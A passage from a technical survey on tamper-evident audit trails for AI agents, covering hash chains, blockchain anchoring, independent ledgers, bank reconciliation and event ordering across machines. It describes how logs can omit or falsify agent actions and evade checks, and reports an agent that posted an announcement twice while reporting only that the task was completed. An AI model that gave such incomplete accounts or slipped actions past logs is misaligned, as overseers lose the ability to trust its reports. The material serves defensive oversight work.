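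| Configuration | Median time per event | 99% of events faster than | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Second versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
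| With blockchain entry | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The occasional slow event comes at the end of a batch, when the software builds the tree and signs the blockchain transaction. A real system could do that in the background. The paper describes the 512 bytes as an addition, but it is the full size of an event, 240 bytes more than in the plain log. In a replay of 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, full protection added about 14 microseconds per event.

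The Merkle tree's perfect score assumes that the attacker changes a record but leaves the saved root alone. An attacker who controls the whole machine can rebuild the tree as easily as the chain, so in practice the score depends on a copy of the root stored outside that machine.

The last column has the most important result. A second version of a log is internally consistent, and none of the first four configurations detected one. In the fifth, the researchers caught all ten by comparing their roots with those on the blockchain. They tested no other kind of anchor, but an auditor with the original roots in a spreadsheet would also have caught all ten. The test therefore shows the value of an outside copy, not of a blockchain in particular.

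To estimate the cost, the researchers made 100 entries on a test network and measured the computing work each required. They assumed typical fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a "layer 2" network, which bundles many transactions before recording them on Ethereum. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one event per second.

| Events per checkpoint | Longest exposure | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
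|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At these prices, a checkpoint every minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the layer 2 network and about $9,900 on Ethereum itself. Fees change a lot, but the gap is wide enough to make layer 2 the clear choice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the prototype's limits. It can't record actions that bypass it, or messages that agents exchange outside their tools. Anything it writes after an intruder takes over the machine may be false. If the blockchain is unreachable, the agent keeps working and its actions stay exposed for longer. A root on a blockchain can't restore a lost record, so the company still needs a copy of the log on another machine.

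### The case for a blockchain

The argument for a blockchain is that it can help settle disputes between organisations that never agreed on a referee. A supplier in another country may have no reason to trust the company's auditor, or a transparency service it has never heard of. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a public blockchain is the only option they compare that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. Once the supplier knows which blockchain account belongs to the company, it sees the same list of roots as everyone else, so the company would find it hard to hide a second log.

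Part of the problem returns because a verifier has to find out which account that is. The researchers suggest that the company publish it elsewhere, for example in a signed document. Unless the company does this before a dispute, it could anchor two logs from two accounts and later point to whichever suits it. The company therefore has to commit to something in advance, and naming two or three witnesses in the supplier's contract takes about as much effort. The researchers accept that an agreed auditor with a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler.

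The invoice company has contracts with its suppliers and its bank, so several witnesses and a daily timestamp would be enough. A blockchain makes more sense when agents deal with strangers, for instance in an open marketplace where buyers and sellers meet once. The layer 2 fees are too small to decide the matter. Permanence is a stronger reason to hesitate, because the company can never withdraw what it has published, including when its agents were active.

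### Systems that can reach no witness

Some agents can't contact anyone, such as robots working underwater or underground and agents at sites that forbid outside connections. Sparysh and Verteletskyi designed PALA-1 for these cases. It links records in a hash chain but doesn't sign each one, partly to save power. On an ordinary workstation, they found that signing a record took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing its header.

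The format requires the checking program to answer three questions separately. The program can check whether the records are consistent with each other using the log alone. To detect missing records at the end, it needs the latest fingerprint stored outside the log, such as in the operating system's protected password store. Only an outside witness can confirm that the log existed at a particular time. An owner who controls the device can discard its history, start a new log and present the robot as new. A hardware counter that only goes up makes this harder because it doesn't return to zero when a new log starts.

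When the robot is back in contact, it can send its latest fingerprint to a witness and add a record of which entries the witness covered. The checking program then reports those entries as witnessed and the rest as unwitnessed. If the robot has been underground for three weeks, the witness's date shows only that the log existed on the day the robot came back up. Someone could have rewritten all three weeks of entries the night before. If the mine's owner and the robot's operator are different companies, the owner's staff can shorten the period that could be rewritten undetected by copying the 64-character fingerprint onto paper at the end of each shift.

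## Detecting actions that were never recorded

Suppose the harness pays the supplier but never writes a record of the payment. The next event, Ana's pause, gets the next sequence number, and its prev_hash contains the fingerprint of the last record before the payment. The sequence numbers have no gap, every link matches and every signature is valid. If a witness signs a checkpoint that evening, the checkpoint will verify just as it would for a complete log.

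A hash chain protects the integrity of existing records but doesn't ensure that every action was recorded. An outside witness can reveal that someone deleted records after they were written, but it can't detect actions that the harness never recorded. Zorz's article on halo-record nonetheless presents a witness as the remedy for missing records.

Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded sales happened and whether the books are complete. For the first test, they start from the books and look for outside evidence. For the second, they start with outside evidence, such as confirmations from other companies, and trace it into the books. Auditors of an agent's log often have no outside evidence to start from.

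### Why a company's own log can't confirm compliance

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the audited party's records can never confirm that every action followed a policy. Suppose the company claims that every payment its agent made in November had a valid grant. The agent may have made two payments, both with grants, or it may have made those two and a third without a grant, which the harness didn't log. The records would be the same in either case.

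The company hands over the same log in both histories, so any rule the auditor applies must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, a sound rule (one that never gives a wrong verdict) can only answer "undecidable".

A log alone can't show whether it is complete, because there could always be another payment that nobody recorded. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the company's records don't solve this, because an unrecorded payment affects none of them.

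The claim is much easier to disprove. If a payment certainly took place and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing. Email tx-23 disproved the document firm's claim this way.

The fourth email in the same case shows that an independent record can reveal an action missing from the agent's log without establishing who took it. The agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check, but it contains only three external emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the email, but without knowing who sent it, an auditor can't say that the agent broke the policy. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway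 record which program submitted each email, which would have settled the question.

Their proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party may omit an action but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited party can't alter those records, and that any approval under Ana's account is hers.

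Assuming that the company never invents actions is generous to it. Without that assumption, confirmation is even harder, because more histories fit the same log. The assumption matters more for disproof, which may rely on the company's own entry to show that the agent acted. The assumption that the writers are independent needs the most checking in practice; in the example, the mail gateway and the agent belong to the same firm.

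The standard of proof is also strict, whereas financial auditors accept a small risk of being wrong. A company whose log has matched its bank's records for years deserves more trust than one that has never compared them, but only because of the comparisons. The example is invented, and the method still needs to be tested on real records.

### False records that pass their own checks

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the records that real harnesses write. The study first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly programming tools, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None did. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

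A language model examined the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no such record in any of the sixteen. This finding depends on two models reading code, because human annotators re-judged only other properties. On those, they agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 verdicts, just short of the 80% the researchers had required. The finding is consistent with *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which describes most agents' logs as simple JSON files that the agents' own tools can overwrite.

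The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. Half of the records omitted a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28, as designed, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Omissions also happened without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects them, prompts the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The harness never executed those calls, but an investigator may still need to know what an agent attempted. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

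They also tested whether a careful reader could notice a problem. They copied 115 records of programming runs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Three AI models and twenty people then judged the records one at a time, without seeing the other version. Three of the people judged each record, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
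|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most altered records mainly because it tended to flag records whether or not they had been altered. The same three models could use the records to identify the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they couldn't tell whether the records were true.

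Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked outright whether a record was faithful, Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and to 11 of 14 faithful ones. Newer models may read more carefully, but they can't detect an omission by reading if the record looks like a faithful one.

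### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy, an independent record they call a ledger. A separate program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. The harness couldn't write to this ledger.

A checking program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It classed anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an addition or a rewrite. It found every omission and every invented sentence in the 28 deliberately false records.

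The harder tests used records the rules hadn't been written for, and the program saw only one version of each. "Rules fixed first" means the researchers had committed to every rule and exception before the runs.

| Test | Alterations found | Omissions found | Unaltered records wrongly accused of an added or changed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, new records | 109 of 115 | 43 of 44 | 1 of 115 |
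| Three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 56 |

The middle row is the best evidence. The first row shows only one false alarm because the researchers added some exceptions after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had chosen in advance, the program wrongly flagged 37 of the 115. The 52 in the last row includes five omissions that the program counted only after the researchers corrected how it read one harness's database.

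Zero false alarms could also mean that the rules were too lax to flag anything, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task. The program flagged all 199. In the middle test, the search for omissions also correctly reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had again dropped tool calls.

The study tested only programming tasks of seven minutes or less, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The program didn't check the prompts that the harness wrote. The ledger's log of model traffic lacks the last tool result of each run, because the harness never sends that result to the model.

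A ledger of model traffic can also contain false results. In another test, the harness reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the ledger was wrong too. The process log still contained the test program's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where one occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a harness that reports a payment to the model as failed when it succeeded, which only a record from the bank would reveal.

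### Where an independent record can be written

The invoice company can get an independent record from several places, and each of them misses something.

| Place | What its record shows | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between harness and model | Requests to the model and its replies, including proposed payments | Whether the harness carried out a proposal; anything it did without the model | The company |
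| Tool gateway, between harness and bank | Requests to the bank and the answers | Requests sent by another route | The company |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The business meaning of an action; anything on other machines | Whoever administers the machine |
| Receiving service, such as the bank | Requests that arrived and what the service did | Actions that went elsewhere | The service |
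| Model provider | Its own copy of requests and replies | The same as a model gateway, plus calls to other providers | The provider |

A gateway's record is complete only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. If the harness also has the bank's API key, it can call the bank directly, even if it has promised to use the gateway. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires restricting access to credentials so that actions must go through the checking layer, rather than relying on convention. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies the same rule to approvals by giving the credential only to the component that checks the approval and then carries out the action.

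The tool gateway should log the bank's answer as well as its own decision, since permission doesn't prove that the payment took place.

*LogAct* (2026) has the agent write each step to a shared log and execute only the actions it reads back from there, so an agent operating normally can't skip the log. An intruder with the bank's key could still skip it, so the key has to be out of reach here too.

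A harness may log "run script" without recording what the script did, but the operating system handles every file and connection the script opens. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that records these operations on Linux and links them to the agent's exchanges with its model. The program slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, and it links an action to a model's reply if the two come within about half a second of each other. If the invoice agent saved a file of payments at noon and the company's banking software uploaded it at six, AgentSight would miss the connection. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each file the agent writes, and any program on the machine that later opens the file inherits the label. The labelling slowed similar tasks by 4.5% to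 8%. The researchers haven't yet measured how often the labels link unrelated events or miss real links, so an auditor should treat the links they suggest as leads.

For payments, the best independent record usually comes from the bank that received the instruction. The bank has a record of what it paid, has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts, and isn't controlled by the company's engineers. Many other services have no equivalent of a bank statement.

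*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should issue a signed receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt without the service's key. But Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted the protocol and services have little reason to.

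Even with receipts, the owner may see an incomplete record, because the log's operator can withhold some of them. If the log contains twenty receipts and the operator returns ten, all ten pass every check, so the checks don't reveal that any are missing. Figuera suggests that the owner download the whole log, use several logs, or require a signed statement that the list is complete.

### Reconciling the agent's log with the bank's

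Reconciliation means matching two records of the same events and explaining any entries that don't match. Before either looks at the records, the company and the auditor should agree on which period and accounts to cover, which fields must match, and how long to wait for a late entry. Otherwise the company could choose an explanation for each discrepancy after seeing it.

The auditor also needs to know that the bank's list is complete. The opening balance, plus money received and minus money paid, should equal the closing balance. If it doesn't, a transaction is missing or wrong.

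The program groups requests that share an idempotency key, since they are attempts at one payment. It then matches each group to a bank payment by key or transaction number, and compares the account, amount and currency. Each bank payment can match only one group. The table shows an invented result for Monday 16 November.

| Agent's log | Bank's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 7730, 900 euros, paid | 900 euros on Monday | Match |
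| Invoice 7731, 4,200 euros, two requests with one key | 4,200 euros on Monday, once | Match, with a retry |
| Invoice 7732, 310 euros, paid | 310 euros on Tuesday | Match, with a late entry |
| Invoice 7733, 640 euros, paid | Nothing by Thursday | Unmatched in the log |
| Invoice 7734, 75 euros, paid | 750 euros on Monday | Amounts differ |
| Invoice 7735, 480 euros, two requests with different keys | 480 euros on Monday, twice | Two matches, but a double payment |
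| No record | 1,150 euros on Monday | Unmatched at the bank |

**Unmatched entries.** The program has to check the bank's list against the log to find the 1,150 euro payment, which is missing from the log. It also has to check the log against the bank's list to find invoice 7733, which the agent marked as paid although no money left the account. The agent may have misread an error message, or somebody may have invented the record.

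As with the fourth email, it is unclear whether the agent was responsible for the 1,150 euro payment. If the accounts staff and the agent share a bank login, a person may have made it. If the agent has its own credential, the bank's record shows which credential was used for the request, and the auditor can look for a matching grant. If the log of grants is complete and contains none for this payment, the claim that every payment was authorised is false.

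Matching on the invoice number alone would miss the difference between the 75 and 750 euros for invoice 7734. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log at all, from fidelity, whether the log holds enough detail to reconstruct it. A log without amounts would have full coverage here but not enough detail to reveal the extra 675 euros.

**Late entries.** Invoice 7732 reached the bank after Monday's cut-off, so the payment went out on Tuesday. The program should mark the payment as pending on Monday and as unmatched only after the agreed wait, perhaps three banking days. An auditor who checks all of November therefore also needs bank records for the first few days of December.

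Entries can also reach the agent's log late. If the harness crashed after sending a request, it may record the outcome an hour later, and the earlier record of the request makes the late entry believable. If a complete record of the 1,150 euros appears on Wednesday, after the auditor has asked about it, a checkpoint from Monday evening can show that the record wasn't in the log then.

**Retries.** The two requests for invoice 7731 are harmless because they share a key and the bank paid once. The requests for invoice 7735 have different keys, so the program matches each to a real payment and finds nothing wrong. To catch the double payment, it also has to group payments by invoice.

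An agent can leave an action out of its report even when it behaves carefully. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement and got no response in time. It checked the list of recent posts, then published again. The first request went through later, so the announcement appeared twice, but the agent reported only that the task was completed. An auditor who relied on that report would have missed the duplicate.

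Idempotency keys prevent this only while the service stores them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets a default of 24 hours, after which the same key would trigger a new action. If a payment fails on Friday afternoon, a retry on Monday would fall outside that window. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes the time period in the key, so software that recalculates the key for a later attempt could get a different one. For invoices, the reconciliation program should check for repeats over weeks.

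The bank's records cover only money that passed through the bank, so they don't show whether the agent read confidential files, emailed a supplier or attempted a payment that the harness blocked. Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators name a second writer for each type of consequential action. The company might use the bank for payments, the mail gateway for emails and the database server for file access.

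### Cost, privacy and dishonest operators

These methods add little overhead for an agent that takes seconds to pay an invoice. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the model gateway added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it saved repeated copies of some files. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per receipt, and each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

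People's time costs more because somebody has to investigate every mismatch. An untuned comparison can create a lot of this work, as the 37 false alarms in 115 records show. The company should start with payments, because the bank already has records of them and a single missed fraud could cost more than months of checking.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full copy of the agent's exchanges with its model would contain every invoice and email the agent read, and a second copy gives intruders another place to find this data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long logs are kept, but acknowledges that logs shared between organisations need more work.

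The simplest protection is to collect less. Zhao and colleagues want the second record to hold only the fields the agreed rule needs. For the invoice agent, these are the key, transaction number, account, amount, currency and time, all of which the bank already has. Halo-record and Figuera's receipts both store hashes of an action's inputs instead of the inputs. A hash protects a long email well, but it doesn't protect an amount that someone could guess, and the fingerprints in Sharif's format have the same weakness. Figuera's encryption prevents such guessing, although outsiders can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts came from the same access token.

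The hardest case is a dishonest company that runs both the harness and the gateway, because it can leave the same payment out of both records and they will still match. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest, but they also tested a way to check it against the model provider's own copies of model calls. For the runs whose rules were fixed in advance, they retrieved copies of all 708 calls, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so the other 158 had no outside confirmation.

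The auditor should get the bank's records and the provider's copies directly from each of them, because the company could remove a line from a file it exports itself. Collusion is still possible, so Figuera relies on actions that involve several independent services, all of which would have to take part in the collusion.

An auditor can't compare the log with records from an account they don't know about. If the company has given its agent access to an account at a second bank, the first bank's records will still match the log even when the agent makes unlogged payments through the second. The company's tax filings or a supplier's receipts might reveal the second account. Until something does, the auditor can confirm only that the log and the first bank's records agree.

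## Putting events from several machines in order

Each machine that writes records has its own clock, so sorting the merged records by time can misorder events that happen close together.

Suppose the agent wants to pay a bill for 6,000 euros, which needs Ana's approval because it is above the agent's limit of 5,000. Ana approves the payment on the company's approval server, whose clock is 20 milliseconds fast. Fifteen milliseconds later, Ben uses the authorisation server, whose clock is 20 milliseconds slow, to withdraw the agent's permission to pay.

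| Event | Actual time | Time in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the payment | 10:30:00.100 | 10:30:00.120 |
| Ben withdraws the permission | 10:30:00.115 | 10:30:00.095 |

In the merged trail, the withdrawal comes 25 milliseconds before the approval, so Ana appears to have approved a payment by an agent that had already lost its permission. If the clock errors had been reversed, the order would have been right, but the gap would have looked like 55 milliseconds. An auditor who knows the clocks may differ by up to 40 milliseconds can trust the order of timestamps that are 55 milliseconds apart, but not 25.

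Errors of this size are normal. Most computers set their clocks over a network using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). In *Logical Physical Clocks*, Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues report that NTP's usual error is tens of milliseconds over the internet and about one millisecond on a local network in ideal conditions, with occasional errors of 100 milliseconds or more. A correction can also set a clock back, so even two records from the same machine may have timestamps in the wrong order.

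Better equipment reduces clock errors. According to *Clocks and Ordering*, a study guide, Google's system of atomic clocks and satellite receivers has kept the error below one millisecond 99% of the time since 2023, and Amazon's cloud now offers something similar. But the company can't choose its bank's clocks, and timestamps can't show which of two events came first if the gap between them is smaller than the error.

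### Happened before

In 1978, Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if any of these is true:

1. Both took place on the same machine, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* happened before some other event that happened before *b*.

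Two events are concurrent if no such path connects them in either direction. Ana's approval and Ben's withdrawal are concurrent because no message connects them, and they would be concurrent even if they were an hour apart. A path from one event to another means that the first could have influenced the second, but it didn't necessarily do so.

### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

A Lamport clock is a counter on each machine that has nothing to do with the time of day. Mattern, in *Logical Time*, gives the rules:

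```
local event or sending:    C = C + 1     (the message carries the new C)
receiving a message t:     C = max(C, t) + 1
```

With a vector clock, each machine *i* keeps a list *V* with one counter for every machine:

```
any event:                 V[i] = V[i] + 1     (a message carries the whole list)
receiving a message T:     then also V[k] = max(V[k], T[k]) for every k
```

The table applies both sets of rules to the 6,000-euro payment. All counters start at zero, and each list gives the approval server first, then the authorisation server, then the harness.

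| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Approval server sends Ana's approval to the harness | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Authorisation server withdraws the permission | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Harness receives the approval | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Authorisation server sends notice of the withdrawal to the harness | 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Harness sends the payment request to the bank | 3 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Harness receives the notice | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

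If one event happened before another, it has a smaller Lamport number, but a smaller number doesn't prove that it happened before. The approval has number 1 and the payment request has number 3, and a path connects the approval to the request. The withdrawal also has number 1, but the harness hadn't heard about it when it sent the request. A reader who assumed that an event with a smaller number always influenced later ones would wrongly conclude that the harness knew about the withdrawal and paid anyway. Lamport numbers can only rule out influence. The payment request, at 3, can't have influenced the sending of the notice, at 2, and two different events with the same number must be concurrent.

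Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. The approval, at 1, 0, 0, therefore happened before the payment request, at 1, 0, 2. The withdrawal, at 0, 1, 0, has a larger second counter than the request but a smaller first and third, so neither happened before the other and they are concurrent. The request's counters also show that information about one event from the approval server and none from the authorisation server could have reached the harness by then. This is evidence against any complaint from Ben that the agent ignored him.

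A vector clock needs a counter for every machine, and Mattern cites a proof that in general no shorter list can represent the same relations. A message can leave out counters that haven't changed since the last message to the same receiver, which often saves most of the space. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of agents in which every message carries a vector clock. That seems manageable for a fixed group, but less so for a company that starts thousands of short-lived agents a day.

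### Phone calls, false counters and real time

Suppose Ana phones Ben just after approving the payment, and the call leads him to withdraw the permission. Her approval influenced his decision, but the vector clocks show the two events as concurrent because no message passed between the servers. Lamport describes the same problem, using a phone call between two cities as his example. One of his remedies is for the caller to pass on the timestamp of the first request, so that the other person can ask for a later timestamp for the second. The company's control panel could include a field where Ben identifies the record he is responding to, but he will probably leave it blank when he is in a hurry.

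Vector clocks also depend on each machine updating and reporting its clock correctly. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (2026) explains that a usable definition of causal order can refer only to events on machines that work correctly, because a faulty machine may do anything. A harness that falsifies its record could receive the notice, pay anyway and write 1, 0, 2 as if the notice had never arrived.

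Fingerprints give better evidence, but only when they are present. If the harness's record contains the fingerprint of the withdrawal record, the harness's record must have been written later, because nobody could have known the fingerprint before the withdrawal record existed. A missing fingerprint doesn't prove that the harness hadn't received the notice. The authorisation server should therefore ask the harness to acknowledge every notice with a signed message that includes the harness's latest sequence number. A dishonest harness could still pay first and acknowledge later, but the authorisation server's log would show a long delay.

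An auditor sometimes needs to know which of two operations came first in real time, even if no information passed between them. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) studies this problem for programs that share one computer's memory. In the paper's model, one operation precedes another if it ends before the other starts. A monitor outside the operations can't observe those exact moments, so it must write its own records near them. The paper proves that such a monitor will either miss some real precedences or report some false ones, even if its own records are in perfect order.

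Where the monitor writes its records determines which errors it can make. If it writes one record before an operation starts and another after it ends, every precedence it reports is real, but it may miss some. If it writes both records during the operation, it misses none but may report false ones. Recording only the start or only the end gives neither guarantee.

This is another reason to write records before and after an action, since wrongly finding that the harness paid after the withdrawal is worse than leaving the order undecided. If the record that closes the withdrawal precedes the record that opens the payment, the withdrawal was complete before the payment request went out. If the two pairs of records overlap, the auditor should report that the order is unknown. The proof concerns shared memory, but the reasoning also applies to several machines that write to one log, provided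 each machine waits for the log to confirm the opening record before it acts.

### Hybrid logical clocks

An investigator can't use Lamport numbers to look up what happened around 10:30. Kulkarni and colleagues' hybrid logical clock combines the time of day with a counter. Each timestamp contains the latest time the machine has read from its own clock or received in a message, and the counter distinguishes events that share that time.

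Say the harness receives Ana's approval, stamped 10:30:00.120, when its own clock shows 10:30:00.105. With ordinary timestamps, the message would seem to arrive 15 milliseconds before it was sent. The hybrid clock stamps the receipt 10:30:00.120 with counter 1, which puts it just after the sending.

An event that happened before another always has the smaller hybrid stamp. The stamps also stay within the clock error of ordinary time, fit into 64 bits, and keep moving forward when a clock jumps back. A machine should ignore any message whose stamp is implausibly far ahead, because otherwise one bad clock would push every machine's stamps forward. As with Lamport clocks, a smaller stamp doesn't prove a causal path. Ben's withdrawal would still be stamped 10:30:00.095 and sort ahead of the approval.

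### Deciding on a single order

A payment is either permitted or not, so the company needs a single order for approvals and withdrawals, even concurrent ones. Lamport's solution sorts events by their numbers and breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the machines. Every machine then arrives at the same list, but none can finalise its list until it has heard from all the others, so one crashed machine holds up the rest.

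A simpler method is to use a sequencer, a single component that gives each accepted event its place in the order. In *L3M* (2026), a harness design, other components may only send signals to a queue, and only the sequencer adds numbered records to the log. *LogAct* uses a shared log in which every entry has a position and a clock time. People's messages and policy changes go into the same log as the agent's actions, so their positions show which policy was in force for each action.

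The sequencer's numbering determines which event counts as first, regardless of which happened first in real time. If the withdrawal of permission is record 57 and the payment request is record 58, the request came too late, whatever the clocks showed. This works for permissions, which the company controls, but not for the payment itself. The bank controls when it pays, and the sequencer can only number the report of the payment.

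Numbering events as they arrive can also put them in the wrong order, as Lamport pointed out. Suppose the approval server sends Ana's approval to the sequencer and then to the harness, and the harness's payment request reaches the sequencer before the approval does. The trail then lists the payment request before its approval. To prevent this, the approval server should wait for the sequencer's confirmation before it contacts the harness. Alternatively, the sequencer can hold back a record until it has received the event listed as its cause.

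If the sequencer crashes, all numbering stops, and a harness that needs a number before each payment has to wait. A break in the network has the same effect on any machine that can't reach the sequencer. Starting a replacement is risky because the old sequencer may still be running on the other side of the break, and the two could then give the same number to different events.

### Agreement among several servers

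A consensus protocol lets several servers keep one numbered log even if some of them crash. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, introduced a widely used one called Raft. With five servers, it works like this:

1. The servers elect a leader, which needs at least three votes. Each election begins a new numbered term, and servers reject messages from a leader with an older term.
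2. The leader gives each new record the next number and sends copies to the other servers.
3. Once three servers, including the leader, have stored the record, it is committed and its place is final.
4. If the leader goes silent, the others hold an election. A server votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own.

Any two groups of three servers out of five share at least one server. At least one voter in every election therefore has the latest committed record, and that server won't vote for a candidate that lacks the record.

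If the network splits into groups of three and two, the group of three can carry on, and it elects a new leader if the old one is in the smaller group. The old leader may still accept records, but it can't commit them, and the new leader's records overwrite them when the connection returns. So the harness must wait until a record is committed before it pays. The company should send witnesses checkpoints that cover only committed records. Otherwise, after an ordinary network fault, the new leader could overwrite a record that a checkpoint already covers, which would look like tampering.

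Copying a record to a majority of servers takes one round of messages, which Ongaro and Ousterhout put at 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, depending on the storage. After a leader crashes, the log is unavailable for about as long as the servers wait before starting an election. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend a wait of 150 to 300 milliseconds. When they crashed the leader of a five-server group 1,000 times, with waits chosen at random between 150 and 200 milliseconds, the longest gap without a leader was 513 milliseconds. Servers on different continents would need more time.

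| Method | Delay for each record | If a machine crashes | If the network splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport numbers with a tie-break | Until every machine has been heard from | Nobody can finalise the order | Nobody can finalise the order |
| One sequencer | One round trip to the sequencer | Numbering stops if it was the sequencer | Only machines that can reach the sequencer continue |
| Raft with five servers | One round trip to the leader, plus 0.5–20 ms | Two servers can fail; losing the leader usually costs under a second | Only the side with at least three servers continues |

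Wrong clocks can make a Raft cluster unavailable, but they can't corrupt the order of events. Raft assumes that every server follows the protocol. A company that runs all five servers can rewrite the log on all of them, so the audit trail still needs outside witnesses.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) coordinates several agent controllers through a log replicated by a protocol such as Raft. The invoice company can manage with one sequencer per run and a copy of the log elsewhere, because suppliers can wait ten minutes while a server restarts. Raft is worth the extra machines if the agents do urgent work or a supervisor's command must get through at any hour.

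The company and its bank are unlikely to share a sequencer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations, but does not specify how. The company and bank can exchange fingerprints with each message, as the company does with its payment provider, and accept that the remaining events have no proven order.

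### Occurrence, receipt and recording

The order of events may depend on whether they are sorted by when they occurred, when the harness was notified of them or when the harness recorded them. Suppose all the clocks are correct and the harness sends its payment request at 10:30:00.150.

| Event | Occurred | Harness received the news | Harness recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben withdraws the permission | 10:30:00.115 | 10:30:00.290 | 10:30:00.295, as record 31 |
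| The bank pays | 10:30:00.200 | 10:30:00.280 | 10:30:00.310, as record 32 |

The agent's permission was withdrawn before the bank paid, but the harness received notice of the payment first. It then recorded the withdrawal first, perhaps because the bank's answer took longer to process. The times of occurrence show that the agent no longer had permission when the bank paid. The time of receipt shows that the harness had not yet received notice of the withdrawal when it sent the request. A reader who had only the record numbers might wrongly conclude that notice of the withdrawal arrived before notice of the payment.

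OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* has an optional field for the time an event occurred, according to the source's clock, and a separate field for the time the collecting software observed it, according to its own clock. When a program exports records to a format with room for only one time, OpenTelemetry recommends using the time of occurrence if there is one and the time of observation otherwise. A reader of the exported records can't tell which clock each time came from, so an audit trail should keep both times.

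### Parallel calls in the Agent Flight Recorder

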